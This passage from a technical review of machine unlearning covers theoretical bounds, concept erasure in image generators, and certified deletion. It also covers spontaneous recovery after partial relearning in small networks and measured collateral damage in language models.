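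They also tested a practical version on a small network whose training data followed a sine curve, apart from some forget points placed at 1.5. After 1,000 passes, the network's largest deviation from the curve was typically 0.84, compared with 1.58 for ordinary training on the retained points alone and about 1,700 for gradient ascent on the forget points.

*Go Beyond Your Means* (2025) applies the same idea when few retained examples are available. Its method, OrthoGrad, removes the part of each unlearning step that lies along the retained examples' gradients, so the step does less damage.

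A language model is a much harder case. The 8-billion-parameter model that Morris and colleagues mention has nearly 1,900 training tokens per parameter, and each token is a prediction to preserve. Many of those predictions depend on the same regularities, so they are not all separate constraints. Even so, probably no deletion would leave them all exactly as they were, and a realistic one would cause small changes in many places.

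### Knowing what to spare

Someone who has only the model and the forget set usually cannot find the right change. The weights (1, 10) also fit a different dataset, in which the forget input is the same but the retained input is (0, 1) with an output of 10. Retraining without the forget input would then give (0, 10) instead of (1, 0). The model and the deletion request are the same in both cases, so no procedure that uses only these two can get both cases right.

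In *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026) use this ambiguity to derive a general lower bound on the gap between such methods' results and those of retraining. One of their examples is a learner that places a threshold at the leftmost positive example. If two datasets both have their leftmost positive at 3, the trained models are identical, even if the next positive is at 5 in the first dataset and 8 in the second. But deleting the example at 3 should move the threshold to 5 for the first dataset and 8 for the second. For a support vector machine, a standard classifier that separates two classes by the widest possible gap, the retrained models can be arbitrarily far apart.

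They also calculate how much information a threshold model would have to store to avoid the problem. With n examples drawn from N possible points, ordinary training keeps about log(N/n) bits of information about the data. Supporting the deletion of any m examples takes on the order of m times as much. A model designed for clean deletion may therefore have to store more information about its training data than an ordinary model does.

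These bounds concern methods that must work for every possible dataset, so they don't show that gradient ascent on the forget set fails on typical data. They also don't apply to a developer who still has the retained data or a record of what each item contributed. *Kathleen Remembers* (2026) gives an example of the second case, a network that stores facts from the text it is reading by adding them into one vector. Recomputing one fact's contribution from the text and subtracting it cut accuracy on that fact from 82.5% to 4.3%, close to the 3.8% expected by chance. Accuracy on the other four facts was 84.1%.

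What unlearning removes can also depend on the model's earlier training. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) reports unlearning experiments on Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, after six different sequences of earlier training. Unlearning suppressed only the targeted text after four of the sequences, but after the other two it also suppressed related text of the kind the paper uses to detect deeper forgetting.

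### Forgetting what the rest implies

All this assumes that the goal is to match the retrained model. If the goal is incapability, damage can be unavoidable.

Suppose a linear model must keep giving 1 for the input (1, 0) and 2 for (0, 1). Its output for (0.6, 0.8) is then 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2, whether or not that input was in the training data. A developer who wants the model to give zero there has to change at least one of the retained answers. The smallest weight change that works moves them to −0.32 and 0.24. Another keeps the first answer correct but lowers the second from 2 to −0.75. A model retrained without that input would also give 2.2, so a developer who wants only to remove the influence of the data doesn't need to change the model.

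Facts can imply each other in the same way. If a model has learned that Anna is Ben's mother and that Ben is Clara's father, it can deduce that Anna is Clara's grandmother. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) introduced the term deep unlearning for making a fact impossible to deduce from the facts that remain, ideally while removing as few other facts as possible. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) describes the task as working backwards from the target fact to choose which supporting facts to remove. A model may not make every deduction its stored facts allow, so the fact that Anna is Clara's grandmother can seem to be gone until someone prompts the model through the steps.

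In a middle case, the retained knowledge suggests the forgotten answer without determining it. Forcing the answer down to zero then overshoots, as it does with similar patterns in a Hopfield network. The retrained model, with weights (1, 0), gives 0.995 for the forget input. Changing the weights by a further (0, −9.95) lowers this to zero and leaves the retained answer unchanged, but it moves the unlisted neighbour's output from 0.7 to about −6.3. This time the shift is damage, because the retrained model has no such error.

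### An entanglement bound for image generators

Diffusion models generate an image by removing random noise in steps, guided by a text prompt. For these models, *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues, 2026) derives a lower limit on how much erasing one concept, such as horses, must disturb others.

They look at the activations in one layer at one of these steps. A concept's region consists of the activations produced by prompts whose images show the concept, plus all points within a small radius of those activations. The entanglement coefficient κ is the fraction of the target concept's region that overlaps with the regions of other concepts.

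Suppose the developer wants no prompt to produce a horse with a probability above ε. A prompt that always produced one must then lose at least 1 − ε of that probability. If moving the activations by one unit can change the probability by at most L, they have to move by at least (1 − ε)/L. Prompts for other concepts that fall in the shared part of the region move just as far. If those prompts make up at least a fraction κ of all prompts for other concepts, then

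average movement for other concepts ≥ κ(1 − ε)/L

The proof makes strong assumptions. Wang and colleagues estimated L at about 0.174 by comparing different prompts in the original model, but the proof needs L to hold between the original model and the edited one. An edit to later layers alone might stop horses from appearing without changing these activations, in which case no finite L would work and the bound would guarantee nothing.

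The assumption about how many prompts are affected is harder to accept. For horses, κ is about 0.81, so the proof requires about 81% of the prompts for other concepts to fall in the shared region. But only seven of the other 64 concepts in the study's vocabulary count as neighbours, and if only those seven overlap with horses, at most 11% of the prompts can fall there. The argument is more plausible as a claim about neighbours alone. Even then, it requires nearby activations to move together, and a steep enough edit can move them differently. The change of (0, −10), for example, moved only one of two almost identical inputs.

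The experiments are more convincing than the theorem. The table shows the results of erasing five concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with STEREO, the method that damaged neighbouring concepts most. The last column compares the edited model's success at drawing neighbouring concepts with the original model's.

| Erased concept | Estimated κ | Movement of neighbours' activations | Neighbours still drawn correctly |
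|---|---|---|---|
| Castle | 0.27 | 76 | 32% |
| Cat | 0.77 | 234 | 28% |
| Horse | 0.81 | 233 | 15% |
| Bear | 0.82 | 241 | 14% |
| Dog | 0.89 | 257 | 2% |

Damage to neighbours rises with overlap, but much of it must have another cause. Erasing castles ruined two thirds of the neighbouring images despite the low overlap. The movement figures are also weaker evidence than they look, because Wang and colleagues measured movement in a different layer from overlap. In the layer where they measured movement, castles overlap with their neighbours slightly more than cats do (0.39 against 0.36), yet the cats' neighbours moved three times as far.

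None of the thirteen methods averaged more than 90% success at erasing the target while preserving more than 80% of its neighbours. TRUST came closest, with 94% erasure and 76% preservation. The link with overlap was weaker for five further concepts, where average preservation under four methods fell only from 65% to 59% as κ rose from 0.37 to 0.83. All ten targets were kinds of object, so the results don't cover artistic styles, harmful content or language models. The bound limits how far activations move, which is different from limiting how much ability the model loses.

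### Training a network for clean removal

How a network memorises an example affects how easily that example can be removed. *Memorization Sinks* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2025) analyses a two-layer linear network trained on many examples once each and on one example repeatedly. Each input has a general part, which resembles other inputs, and a private part that identifies it. In a disentangled solution, the network memorises the repeated example using only its private part, so removing that example does not affect others. In an entangled solution, memorising the example also changes the weights that handle general features. Gradient descent tends towards small weights, and under the paper's assumptions the disentangled solution does not have the smallest weights, so training does not find it.

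A model with three weights shows why. The first weight handles a general feature, and the other two handle the private features of examples A and M. A has input (1, 1, 0) and target output 1, while M has input (1, 0, 1) and target output 2. Trained on A alone, the model ends with weights of (0.5, 0.5, 0). It could memorise M by raising only M's private weight, giving (0.5, 0.5, 1.5), but (1, 0, 1) fits both examples with smaller weights overall. Setting M's private weight to zero in that second solution leaves (1, 0, 0). The model still gives the correct output for A, but a trace of M remains because the general weight is 1 instead of the 0.5 learned from A alone.

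This kind of entanglement makes removal harder but not impossible. Deleting only M's private weight no longer works, but someone who has A can still use the method of Block and colleagues, which takes (1, 0, 1) to exactly (0.5, 0.5, 0).

Ghosal and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a language model trained on short children's stories, 100 of which were repeated 128 times. They used two existing methods to find the neurons responsible for the repeated text and switch them off. Both methods harmed the model's general ability more when the repeated text was ordinary stories than when it was random strings of tokens.

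Assigning memorised text to chosen neurons during training is not enough to make it cleanly removable. The researchers trained a model so that repeated stories updated only one group of neurons and all other text updated only the rest. The model learned less well, and removing the memorisation neurons still hurt its performance, because the other neurons had trained alongside them and come to depend on their output.

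Their own method, MemSinks, divides the neurons in each layer it modifies into a shared set (70%), which all text trains, and a pool of sinks (30%). An identifier attached to each document switches on the same small selection of sinks every time the document appears. Other documents mostly use different sinks, so what these sinks memorise survives until the document is repeated. In the shared neurons, training on other text keeps overwriting what was memorised. MemSinks relies on this overwriting, known as catastrophic interference, to keep memorised text out of the shared neurons. After training, the developer removes all the sinks.

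In the small story model, this raised the loss on the repeated stories from nearly zero to about 66% of its level in a model that had not memorised them, while performance on new stories stayed close to that of an ordinarily trained model. In models of 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, it closed at least half of the gap between repeated and unseen stories. Much of the memorised text may therefore still be in the shared neurons. The method also has to be in place before training, and its identifiers must be mostly consistent. It tolerated errors in 10% of them but not in 50%. Ghosal and colleagues tested it on verbatim memorisation, not on skills or hazardous knowledge, and they leave resistance to deliberate extraction for future work.

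### When memorised examples are easier to dislodge

In *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning*, Chang and Khanna (2026) study when gradient-based unlearning moves a network away from its trained state at all. Near that state, they treat each example's loss as a bowl with its lowest point at the current weights. Each step goes downhill on some retained examples and uphill on some examples to be forgotten. The random choice of examples nudges the weights, and they examine whether those nudges die out or grow.

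Whether the weights escape depends on what Chang and Khanna call coherence, the extent to which different examples' bowls are steep in the same directions. If the retained and forgotten examples are coherent, the uphill and downhill pulls largely cancel and the weights stay where they are; otherwise, the weights can escape. Chang and Khanna derive thresholds for both outcomes, and simulations with artificial bowls matched them closely.

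They then apply the theory to a small image network whose inputs combine a shared signal with random noise. When the signal is weak, the network fits its training data by memorising the noise. The noise in one example is almost unrelated to the noise in another, so coherence is low and the examples are easier to remove. This agrees with the span condition, since an input unlike all the others lies mostly outside their span and can be changed with little effect on them. It also fits what Ghosal and colleagues found, that random strings could be removed more cleanly than stories.

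Chang and Khanna added noise to images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, to make a network memorise more. After 400 unlearning steps, the average loss on the forget set was 1.4 with the least noise and 5.5 with the most, though results varied widely between runs.

But a network can escape its trained state without the deletion being clean. Guessing evenly among ten classes gives a loss of 2.3, so a loss of 5.5 means the network had become confidently wrong. A model retrained without those photographs would probably do much better than guessing on them, because it would have learned the same classes from other photographs. The theory predicts when unlearning will have an effect, but not whether the result will resemble the retrained model or what will happen to the retained examples once the weights have moved far from the trained state.

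### What a guarantee costs

A developer can also hide a remaining trace with random noise. In certified unlearning, the developer adds enough noise to the weights before publishing them that nobody can reliably distinguish the result from a retrained model with the same kind of noise. The amount of noise needed increases with the distance between the unlearned weights and the retrained ones.

Hu, Duan and Zhang (2026), in *The Forgetting-Retention Dilemma*, work out the cost for a network that learns tasks one after another. As in elastic weight consolidation, a penalty of strength λ holds the weights near their earlier values, but here it treats every weight as equally important. A large λ protects old tasks, including those that someone later asks to delete. If G is the steepest slope of the loss and μ its smallest curvature, the influence of a deleted task after k further tasks is at most

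(G/λ) × (λ/(λ + μ))ᵏ

When μ is 1, ten further tasks reduce this limit to about 0.001G if λ is 1, but only to 0.039G if λ is 9. With the stronger protection, the trace can be 40 times as large.

The noise can be far larger than the trace it hides, because it has to be added to every weight. For the 419,684 weights trained in the experiments, with typical privacy settings (ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, chosen here for illustration), the noise vector would be about 3,100 times as long as the distance it hides. Guaranteeing that even a small trace is hidden can therefore damage the network considerably.

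Hu and colleagues reduce the distance from the retrained weights by storing information about the curvature of each task's loss, which lets them estimate what retraining would have done. On 30 tasks made from CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, this brought the weights to within 0.009 of the retrained ones, compared with 0.084 when they relied on training on later tasks to gradually erase the earlier ones. The method took about 270 seconds, compared with 951 for retraining. As in the analysis by Radić and colleagues, accurate deletion depended on keeping extra information from training.

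The formulas are upper limits on error, so they don't prove that retention and deletion must conflict. A better method might do well at both. The experiments trained only the last three layers, on top of a fixed, pretrained network. In the simplest version of the scheme, the guarantee covers only the published weights. The developer keeps training from an internal copy that lacks the noise and may still contain information about the deleted tasks.

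## Relearning a part brings back the rest: results from small networks

Researchers can test how much a network retains of material it has apparently forgotten by retraining it on some of that material and testing it on the rest. Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski tried this in 1986 with a Boltzmann machine, which is related to the Hopfield network but has units that switch on and off partly at random. It learned to turn the spellings of 20 three-letter words into their meanings. After damaging the network, they retrained it on 18 of the words and found that its performance on the other two also improved, an effect called spontaneous recovery.

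Relearning a part does not always bring back the rest. cybertronai's *Grapheme-sememe synthetic word reading* repeats the experiment with backpropagation and damages the network by setting a random half of its weights to zero. Over 30 runs, the average share of correct output bits for the two words left out of retraining rose only from 80.5% to 82.5%, and the change in individual runs ranged from −10 to +15 points. Retraining for four times as long turned the average gain into a loss of about 5 points. There was no recovery when the words' meanings had no features in common.

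### A hundred random associations

Hinton and Plaut (1987), in *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, found strong recovery among unrelated associations. Their network had 10 input units, 100 hidden units and 10 output units. They trained it on 100 pairs of random ten-bit patterns until it made no mistakes, which took 1,300 passes. They then trained it for 400 passes on five new pairs, which damaged its memory of the original 100, an effect called catastrophic interference.

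Next, they retrained it on 50 of the original pairs and followed the error on both halves for 20 passes. In the early passes, the other half improved almost as much as the retrained half. The same happened when they retrained it on only 10 pairs and left out 90.

Hinton and Plaut wanted to bring old memories back temporarily without losing new ones. They gave each connection a slow weight and a fast weight that shrank by 1% at every update. Retraining mostly changed the fast weights, which temporarily cancelled the damage to the slow ones. Once the fast weights had decayed, the five new associations returned. The recovery of old memories does not depend on fast weights, and Hinton and Plaut's analysis applies equally to a network with one weight per connection.

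### Why the repair spreads

Hinton and Plaut explain the effect with a network of two weights and one output, y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Each association specifies the output for one input, and the pairs of weights that produce that output form a straight line. With two associations, the trained network's weights are at the point where the two lines cross.

For example, suppose a linear network should give 2 for the input (1, 0) and also 2 for (0.6, 0.8). Only the weights (2, 1) do both. If damage moves the weights to (3, 1.5), both outputs become 3. Relearning only the first association, with the smallest change to the weights that corrects it, moves them to (2, 1.5). The second output then drops to 2.4, so most of its error disappears without retraining.

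Other damage gives the opposite result. From (2.8, 0.1), relearning the first association moves the second output from 1.76 to 1.28, further from the target. But if damage of a fixed size is equally likely to go in any direction, the first small step of relearning helps the second association 70% of the time. By the end of relearning, the second association is better than before in 61% of cases, and its squared error has fallen by 36% on average. Hinton and Plaut also note that the transfer weakens as relearning proceeds.

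Relearning one part helps the rest because the overlap between inputs affects both the damage and the repair. Random damage g changes the outputs for inputs a and b by a·g and b·g. If the inputs overlap positively, these errors usually have the same sign, and correcting one output moves the other in the same direction. If the overlap is negative, the errors usually have opposite signs, and correcting one output moves the other in the opposite direction. In both cases, correcting one error tends to reduce the other, and the average benefit is proportional to the square of the overlap. In catastrophic interference, however, the error on the new material has no such connection with the old material, so correcting it can push old answers either way.

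For inputs made of random zeros and ones, two inputs share about half their active units, so their overlap is 0.5 and its square is 0.25. Hinton and Plaut give 0.25 as the expected cosine of the angle between the directions in which the two associations would move the weights. Retraining one association therefore helps another about a quarter as much as training it directly. The contributions add up:

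| Associations retrained | Gain for each retrained one | Gain for each untrained one | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 1 + 9 × 0.25 = 3.25 | 2.5 | 0.77 |
| 50 | 1 + 49 × 0.25 = 13.25 | 12.5 | 0.94 |

The last row is Hinton and Plaut's own example, which they report agrees well with simulations of networks without hidden units. Their derivation simplifies the averaging. The true expected cosine is about 0.17, while 0.25 is the average reduction in squared error when each step is proportional to the gradient. With 0.17, the ratio for 50 retrained associations would still be 0.91.

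Much of this transfer comes from using zeros and ones, which makes even unrelated input patterns overlap. If the values average zero, two random patterns are almost perpendicular in a large network, and the expected transfer between them shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of input units. With 100 input units and 50 retrained associations, the initial ratio is only 0.34. cybertronai's *Fast weights with rehearsal* used patterns of +1 and −1 in a network with 50 input units, and rehearsed 5 of 20 old pairs. Accuracy rose by 22 points on the rehearsed pairs and by 0.9 points on the others. But larger networks can also hold more associations, and Hinton and Plaut point out that the ratio does not depend on size if the number of associations grows with the network and the share retrained stays the same.

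### Recovery and generalisation

A network can improve on items left out of retraining without having retained anything about them. For example, if most of the right answers in a set are "yes", any network trained on a few items will learn to answer "yes" more often and will do better on the rest, even if it was never trained on them.

Atkins and Murre (1998), in *Recovery of unrehearsed items in connectionist models*, separate recovery, which depends on the original learning, from generalisation, which does not. They can be told apart by giving the same partial training to a network that never learned the full set. Any improvement that both networks share is generalisation, and any further improvement in the network that did learn the full set is recovery. Unlearning researchers make the same comparison with a retrained model.

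Atkins and Murre found that networks with hidden units can recover items without generalising to them. When they varied the conditions of learning, recovery was greater where the weights moved further back towards the values they had after the original learning. This supports Hinton and Plaut's explanation that retraining on some associations pushes all the weights back to where they used to be.

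Atkins and Murre did not find this separation in networks without hidden units. One possible reason is that with inputs of zeros and ones, even a new network learns something from each item that carries over to all the others, such as the average answer. Their finding does not hold for all networks without hidden units, since later proofs give conditions under which such networks recover items without generalising.

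### Training on something unrelated

If retraining works by undoing damage to shared weights, training on new material might work too. Harvey and Stone (1995), in *Unicycling Helps Your French*, tested this on a network of the same design as Hinton and Plaut's. After the network learned 100 random pairs, they damaged its weights, either by training it on five new pairs or by adding random noise of about the same size. They then trained it on five more pairs, unrelated to any of the earlier ones, and tracked its performance on the original 100.

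Performance on the old pairs improved after one pass in 241 of 380 runs (63%) when the damage came from new training, and in 248 of 380 (65%) when it came from random noise. The proportion fell below half after the fifth pass in the runs damaged by new training, but stayed above half for all 50 passes in those damaged by noise. The 380 runs all started from a single trained network and reused 20 sets of five pairs, so they are weaker evidence than 380 independent experiments. Harvey and Stone also counted only how often performance improved, not by how much.

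Their explanation treats the weights as a point in a space with one dimension per weight. The trained network is at A, and damage moves it to a point B, which lies on a hypersphere (a sphere in many dimensions) centred on A. Training on the new task then moves the weights in a straight line towards C, where the network performs that task perfectly. Unless B is on the side of the hypersphere that faces C, this line first passes through the inside, so the weights move closer to A for a while and performance on the old task improves.

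The line is more likely to pass through the inside when there are more weights. If C is ten times as far from A as B is, the line passes through the inside for 53% of possible directions of damage with two weights, 84% with 100 weights, and over 99.9% with 1,000.

But the line barely enters the hypersphere. In a space with many dimensions, the directions from A to B and from A to C are almost perpendicular. In this example, the weights get at most about 0.5% closer to A and leave the hypersphere after covering 2% of the distance to C. The geometry therefore predicts an almost certain but tiny and brief improvement.

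Harvey and Stone doubted several of their own assumptions. Training does not usually move the weights in a straight line. The damage from training on other material may be greater in some directions than in others, or may be confined to fewer dimensions than the network has. Many settings of the weights also perform the new task equally well, so training may lead to the nearest one, which depends on where the weights started. Harvey and Stone suggest that such simplifications explain why the effect was weaker than predicted.

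A linear network also helps explain why the benefit fades. Part of the error on a new association comes from the damage, and the rest was there before because the network had never learned the association. Correcting the first part helps old associations for the reason Hinton and Plaut gave. Correcting the second part shifts each old answer up or down at random. These shifts average out at first, when they are small, but squared error grows with the square of a shift, so they do more harm as training continues.

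Some of the improvement may not come from recovered memory. Hinton suggested to Harvey and Stone that it might be related to shrinkage, a statistical effect in which less extreme guesses have a lower average squared error. If training on the new pairs made a damaged network's outputs less extreme, its error on the old pairs could fall even if it recovered nothing about them.

### Forgetting by random drift

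Stone and Jupp (2007), in *Free-Lunch Learning*, proved when recovery occurs in a linear network with n weights and one output. The network first learns two sets of random associations, at most n in total. Random noise, equally likely in every direction, then moves the weights away from the solution. Finally, the network relearns one set completely, and the proof concerns how this changes its error on the other set.

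In a linear network, gradient descent changes the weights only along the inputs it trains on, so relearning removes only the part of the noise that lies in the span of those inputs. The inputs of m relearned associations span m of the n dimensions. On average, relearning them removes a fraction m/n of the squared noise and reduces the squared error on every other association by the same fraction. With 100 weights, relearning 50 of 100 associations halves the squared error on the other 50. Stone and Jupp's simulations gave the same result.

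Unlike the early gains in Hinton and Plaut's network, this recovery lasts after the network has fully relearned the first set. It is also more likely in larger networks. Stone and Jupp proved that relearning helps more often than it harms, and they give a probability of 0.68 that it helps in a network with two weights. If the network relearns half of a full set of associations with normally distributed inputs, their lower bound on that probability is about 90% for 100 weights and 99% for 1,000.

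Spare weights reduce the effect. Relearning 90 associations removes 90% of the error on the others in a network with 100 weights, but only 9% in one with 1,000, because the relearned inputs span a much smaller part of the space. Stone and Jupp infer that removing unused connections would increase recovery. So a network with many spare weights could show little recovery after unlearning, even if the damage left a lot of information behind.

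They also proved that learning new associations gives less recovery on average than relearning old ones. Both kinds of training remove some of the noise, but learning new associations also requires changes unrelated to the noise.

### Forgetting by decay

A year later, Stone and Jupp (2008) reached the opposite conclusion in *Falling towards Forgetfulness*. They kept the linear network and the random associations but changed how the network forgets. They multiplied every weight by the same number r instead of adding noise. Setting r to 0.5, for example, halves every weight and every output.

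Relearning one set of associations now makes the network worse at the other. In simulations with 100 weights and two sets of 50 associations, relearning one set raised the squared error on each association in the other by about (1 − r)² on average. Stone and Jupp proved that, when the size of each set is a fixed fraction of the number of weights, the probability that relearning one set harms the other approaches 1 as the network grows.

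After the weights shrink, an association with correct output d has output rd, so its error is (1 − r)d. To restore the first set of associations, the network adds back just enough weight along the inputs in that set. The amount it adds depends only on the first set's inputs and answers, so it changes the outputs for the other set at random, as likely away from the right answer as towards it. These random changes add to the error that the other set already had. If correct outputs have an average square of 1, as in the simulations, the other set's squared error starts at (1 − r)² and roughly doubles when the network relearns half of the associations.

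The table compares the two kinds of forgetting in a linear network with 100 weights that has learned 100 associations. Each figure is the average squared error on the associations the network does not relearn, divided by its value before relearning. The figures are illustrative and assume normally distributed inputs and answers.

| Associations relearned | After random drift | After shrinking all weights |
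|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 90 | 0.1 | 11 |

The last figure is so high because fitting 90 random associations with 100 weights requires large weights, which produce large outputs on all other inputs.

When r is zero, the network has lost everything and learns the first set from scratch. It gets worse at the second set, so learning one set does not generalise to the other in this setting. The improvement after random drift is therefore recovery in Atkins and Murre's sense, even though the network has no hidden units.

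When r is above zero, no information is missing. If r is 0.1, multiplying every weight by ten restores all the answers exactly. Yet relearning some of the answers makes the others worse, so a test for spontaneous recovery would detect nothing even though the network still contains all the information. Recovery beyond what a never-trained network shows is evidence of a residual trace, but a lack of recovery does not show that the trace is gone.

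Decay may also explain part of cybertronai's weak result with the 20 words. Setting a random half of the weights to zero halves their average contribution to each unit's input, as decay would, and also adds noise. cybertronai instead attributes the difference mainly to backpropagation, which is less inclined than a Boltzmann machine to spread each memory over many units.

### Memories stored one at a time

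The effect of relearning depends on how the network learns as well as how it forgot. Gradient descent can repair damage because it responds to errors, which the Hebb rule ignores. If a Hopfield network of 1,000 units holds 50 random patterns, storing 25 of them again doubles their strength and increases their crosstalk with the other 25. The chance that a given bit in one of those other patterns flips at the first step rises from about one in 260,000 to one in 440, which is about two flipped bits per pattern.

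*What happens when we relearn part of what we previously knew?* (Atkins, 2001) used this difference to compare models of human memory. Models that learn by reducing error over a whole set of items predict that relearning some items helps the rest. Atkins tested four models that add each item separately, including a Hebbian network, and found that they predict relearning some items harms the rest. A new study of human memory broadly supported the prediction of harm.

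Other experiments with people found recovery. *Distributed Representations Accelerate Evolution of Adaptive Behaviours* (Stone, 2007) describes one in which people learned the positions of letters on an unusual keyboard and later forgot some of them. Relearning some of the positions improved their memory of the others. Stone and Jupp note that such studies differ widely in their materials and in whether they test recall or recognition, which may explain why their results conflict.

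### What unlearning does to the weights

Unlearning moves the weights in a direction that depends on the forget set, unlike random drift or uniform decay. In a linear network, this direction determines what relearning can restore. After the network relearns some associations, the only damage left is the part outside the span of their inputs. Stone shows that if all the damage lies inside that span, relearning those associations restores all the others perfectly.

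Suppose a network has learned ten related facts whose inputs have length 1 and an overlap of 0.6 with each other. The correct outputs can be any ten numbers. Unlearning lowers every output by 1, using the smallest change to the weights that does so. Relearning one fact then removes 60% of the error on the other nine, and relearning three removes 82% of the error on the other seven. This is recovery because the other outputs move back towards their own correct values, which cannot be worked out from the relearned facts. If the inputs had no overlap, relearning three facts would not restore any of the others.

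Now suppose the inputs and their overlaps are the same as before, but the correct outputs were chosen at random from +1 and −1, and unlearning sets all ten outputs to zero. The weights then contain nothing about these facts along the directions of their inputs, so relearning three of them doesn't bring back the other seven. Instead, it raises the average squared error on those seven from 1 to 1.22.

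A shared shift of this kind can also arise in nonlinear networks. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026), further training on new facts first hides old ones by pushing the network's answers towards the new ones. Once the network has learned the new facts, the shift disappears and the old answers return, even though the further training included no old facts. According to the paper, its minimal model is deliberately extreme, and this kind of recovery will probably be weaker on real data.

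Stone and Jupp's proofs do not cover language models. The proofs assume a linear network with random associations, at least as many weights as associations, and one simple kind of forgetting. Stone and Jupp warn that their results may have limited application to some nonlinear networks. Facts in text also share regularities, so partial retraining can improve performance on facts left out of the retraining through generalisation as well as recovery.

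## Collateral damage measured in modern models

### More features than dimensions

Each layer of a language model has a fixed number of activations, typically a few thousand, but text has far more properties worth representing, such as being in French or mentioning a dog. Researchers call these properties features. Networks often seem to represent a feature as a direction, and the activations move further in that direction when the feature is stronger.

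A layer with m activations has room for only m directions at right angles to each other, but it can represent more than m features by giving them overlapping directions, which is called superposition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues demonstrated this in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) with small networks that had to pass five features through two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

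The price is interference. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, write the activations as a sum, h = Σ fⱼwⱼ, where fⱼ is the strength of feature j and wⱼ its direction, here of length 1. Reading feature i along its own direction gives

wᵢ·h = fᵢ + Σ_{j≠i} (wᵢ·wⱼ) fⱼ

The second term is crosstalk, as in a Hopfield network. In one example, three features share two dimensions at angles of 120°, so each pair has an overlap of −½. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, the readings are 1, −½ and −½, and a unit that turns negative inputs into zero removes both errors. If all three are equally active, they cancel out, and the result is the same as if none were active. Superposition therefore works best when few features are active at once.

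Suppose an unlearning method deletes feature 1 by removing whatever the activations contain along its direction. Features 2 and 3 each lose a quarter of their strength, the square of their overlap with feature 1. This loss is damage because a network trained on those two features alone could represent each in its own dimension.

Shi and colleagues also give a lower limit on overlap: for d features in m dimensions, the squared overlaps add up to at least d(d − m)/m, counting each pair twice. Deleting one feature in this way therefore removes, on average, at least (d − m)/m features' worth of strength from the others. With 16,384 features in 4,096 dimensions (numbers chosen for illustration), the loss is at least three features' worth. Spread evenly, a loss of three would weaken each of the others by about 0.02%, too little to notice, but it could ruin a few neighbours if it were concentrated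 on them.

Training determines whether the damage falls on related or unrelated knowledge. Shi and colleagues describe toy networks in which features that often occur together form clusters, which would concentrate the damage on related knowledge. Features that rarely occur together can point in opposite directions with little interference in normal use, but deleting one by removing its direction would also destroy the other, even if the two are unrelated.

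Even so, superposition does not make damage inevitable. In the three-feature example, preventing the input from adding w₁ to the activations would delete feature 1 and leave the others intact, just as subtracting the right term deletes a pattern from a Hopfield network. But researchers usually don't know a trained network's features and must estimate them. Elhage and colleagues also warned that it was very unclear how far their results apply to real networks.

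### Damage fades with distance

In *RippleBench*, Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) measured how far damage spreads when a model unlearns hazardous biology. They matched the WMDP biology questions to 584 topics, found the Wikipedia articles closest to each topic, and used a language model to write 352,961 multiple-choice questions about them. They then tested versions of Llama 3 8B that other researchers had modified with eight unlearning methods. With every method, accuracy fell most on topics near the target, and with nearly all of them it recovered as topics became more distant. The recovery was smooth with ELM, while gradient difference caused steep losses at all distances.

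The unlearned models did much worse on the original WMDP questions than on new questions about the same topics. Rinberg and colleagues take this as a sign that current methods suppress particular wordings but leave the underlying concepts in place. Another possible reason is that the WMDP questions are harder, since experts wrote them to test specialised knowledge, while the new ones come from encyclopedia articles.

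Su, Shah and Le (2026), in *PreUnlearn*, found the same decline with distance for ordinary knowledge. They sorted Wikipedia passages into ten subjects and drew 100 forget sets of 50 passages each. After unlearning each set, they tested the model on that set, on other passages about the same subject, and on passages about the other nine subjects. They mainly measured perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token and rises as the model gets worse at predicting a text. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B after gradient ascent with no retain set.

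| Passages | Perplexity after unlearning, relative to before | Accuracy on questions before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget set | 5.20 times | 61.4% | 52.1% |
| Same subject | 3.80 times | 57.9% | 54.3% |
| Other subjects | 2.42 times | 59.0% | 56.2% |

Although perplexity on the forget set rose fivefold, the model still answered most questions about that material correctly. Its accuracy fell almost as much on other subjects (2.9 points) as on the same subject (3.6 points), so knowledge of more distant subjects was less protected than the perplexities suggest.

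The order of the three levels was the same for both models and all three unlearning methods in the study, but the amount of damage varied greatly. On Qwen2.5 7B, gradient ascent raised perplexity on the forget set almost 13-fold. NPO and UNDIAL (which trains the model on adjusted versions of its own outputs) raised it by at most 65% on either model.

### Predicting damage before unlearning

If damage depends on distance, a developer might be able to predict it without running the unlearning. Su and colleagues tried this for pairs of forget and evaluation sets. They predicted the ratio

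ρ = log(perplexity increase on the evaluation set) / log(perplexity increase on the forget set)

where each increase is the perplexity after unlearning divided by the perplexity before. A ratio of 0 means no collateral damage, and 1 means that the evaluation set suffered as much as the forget set. The averages in the table correspond to about 0.81 for the same subject and 0.54 for other subjects.

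Their predictors used 80 measurements of the texts, such as length, variety of vocabulary and similarity between passages. The most informative was the distance between the two sets' average positions in the space of a separate, small language model that places similar texts close together. Properties of the forget set alone were less informative. The predictors did not use the target model's gradients or any result of unlearning.

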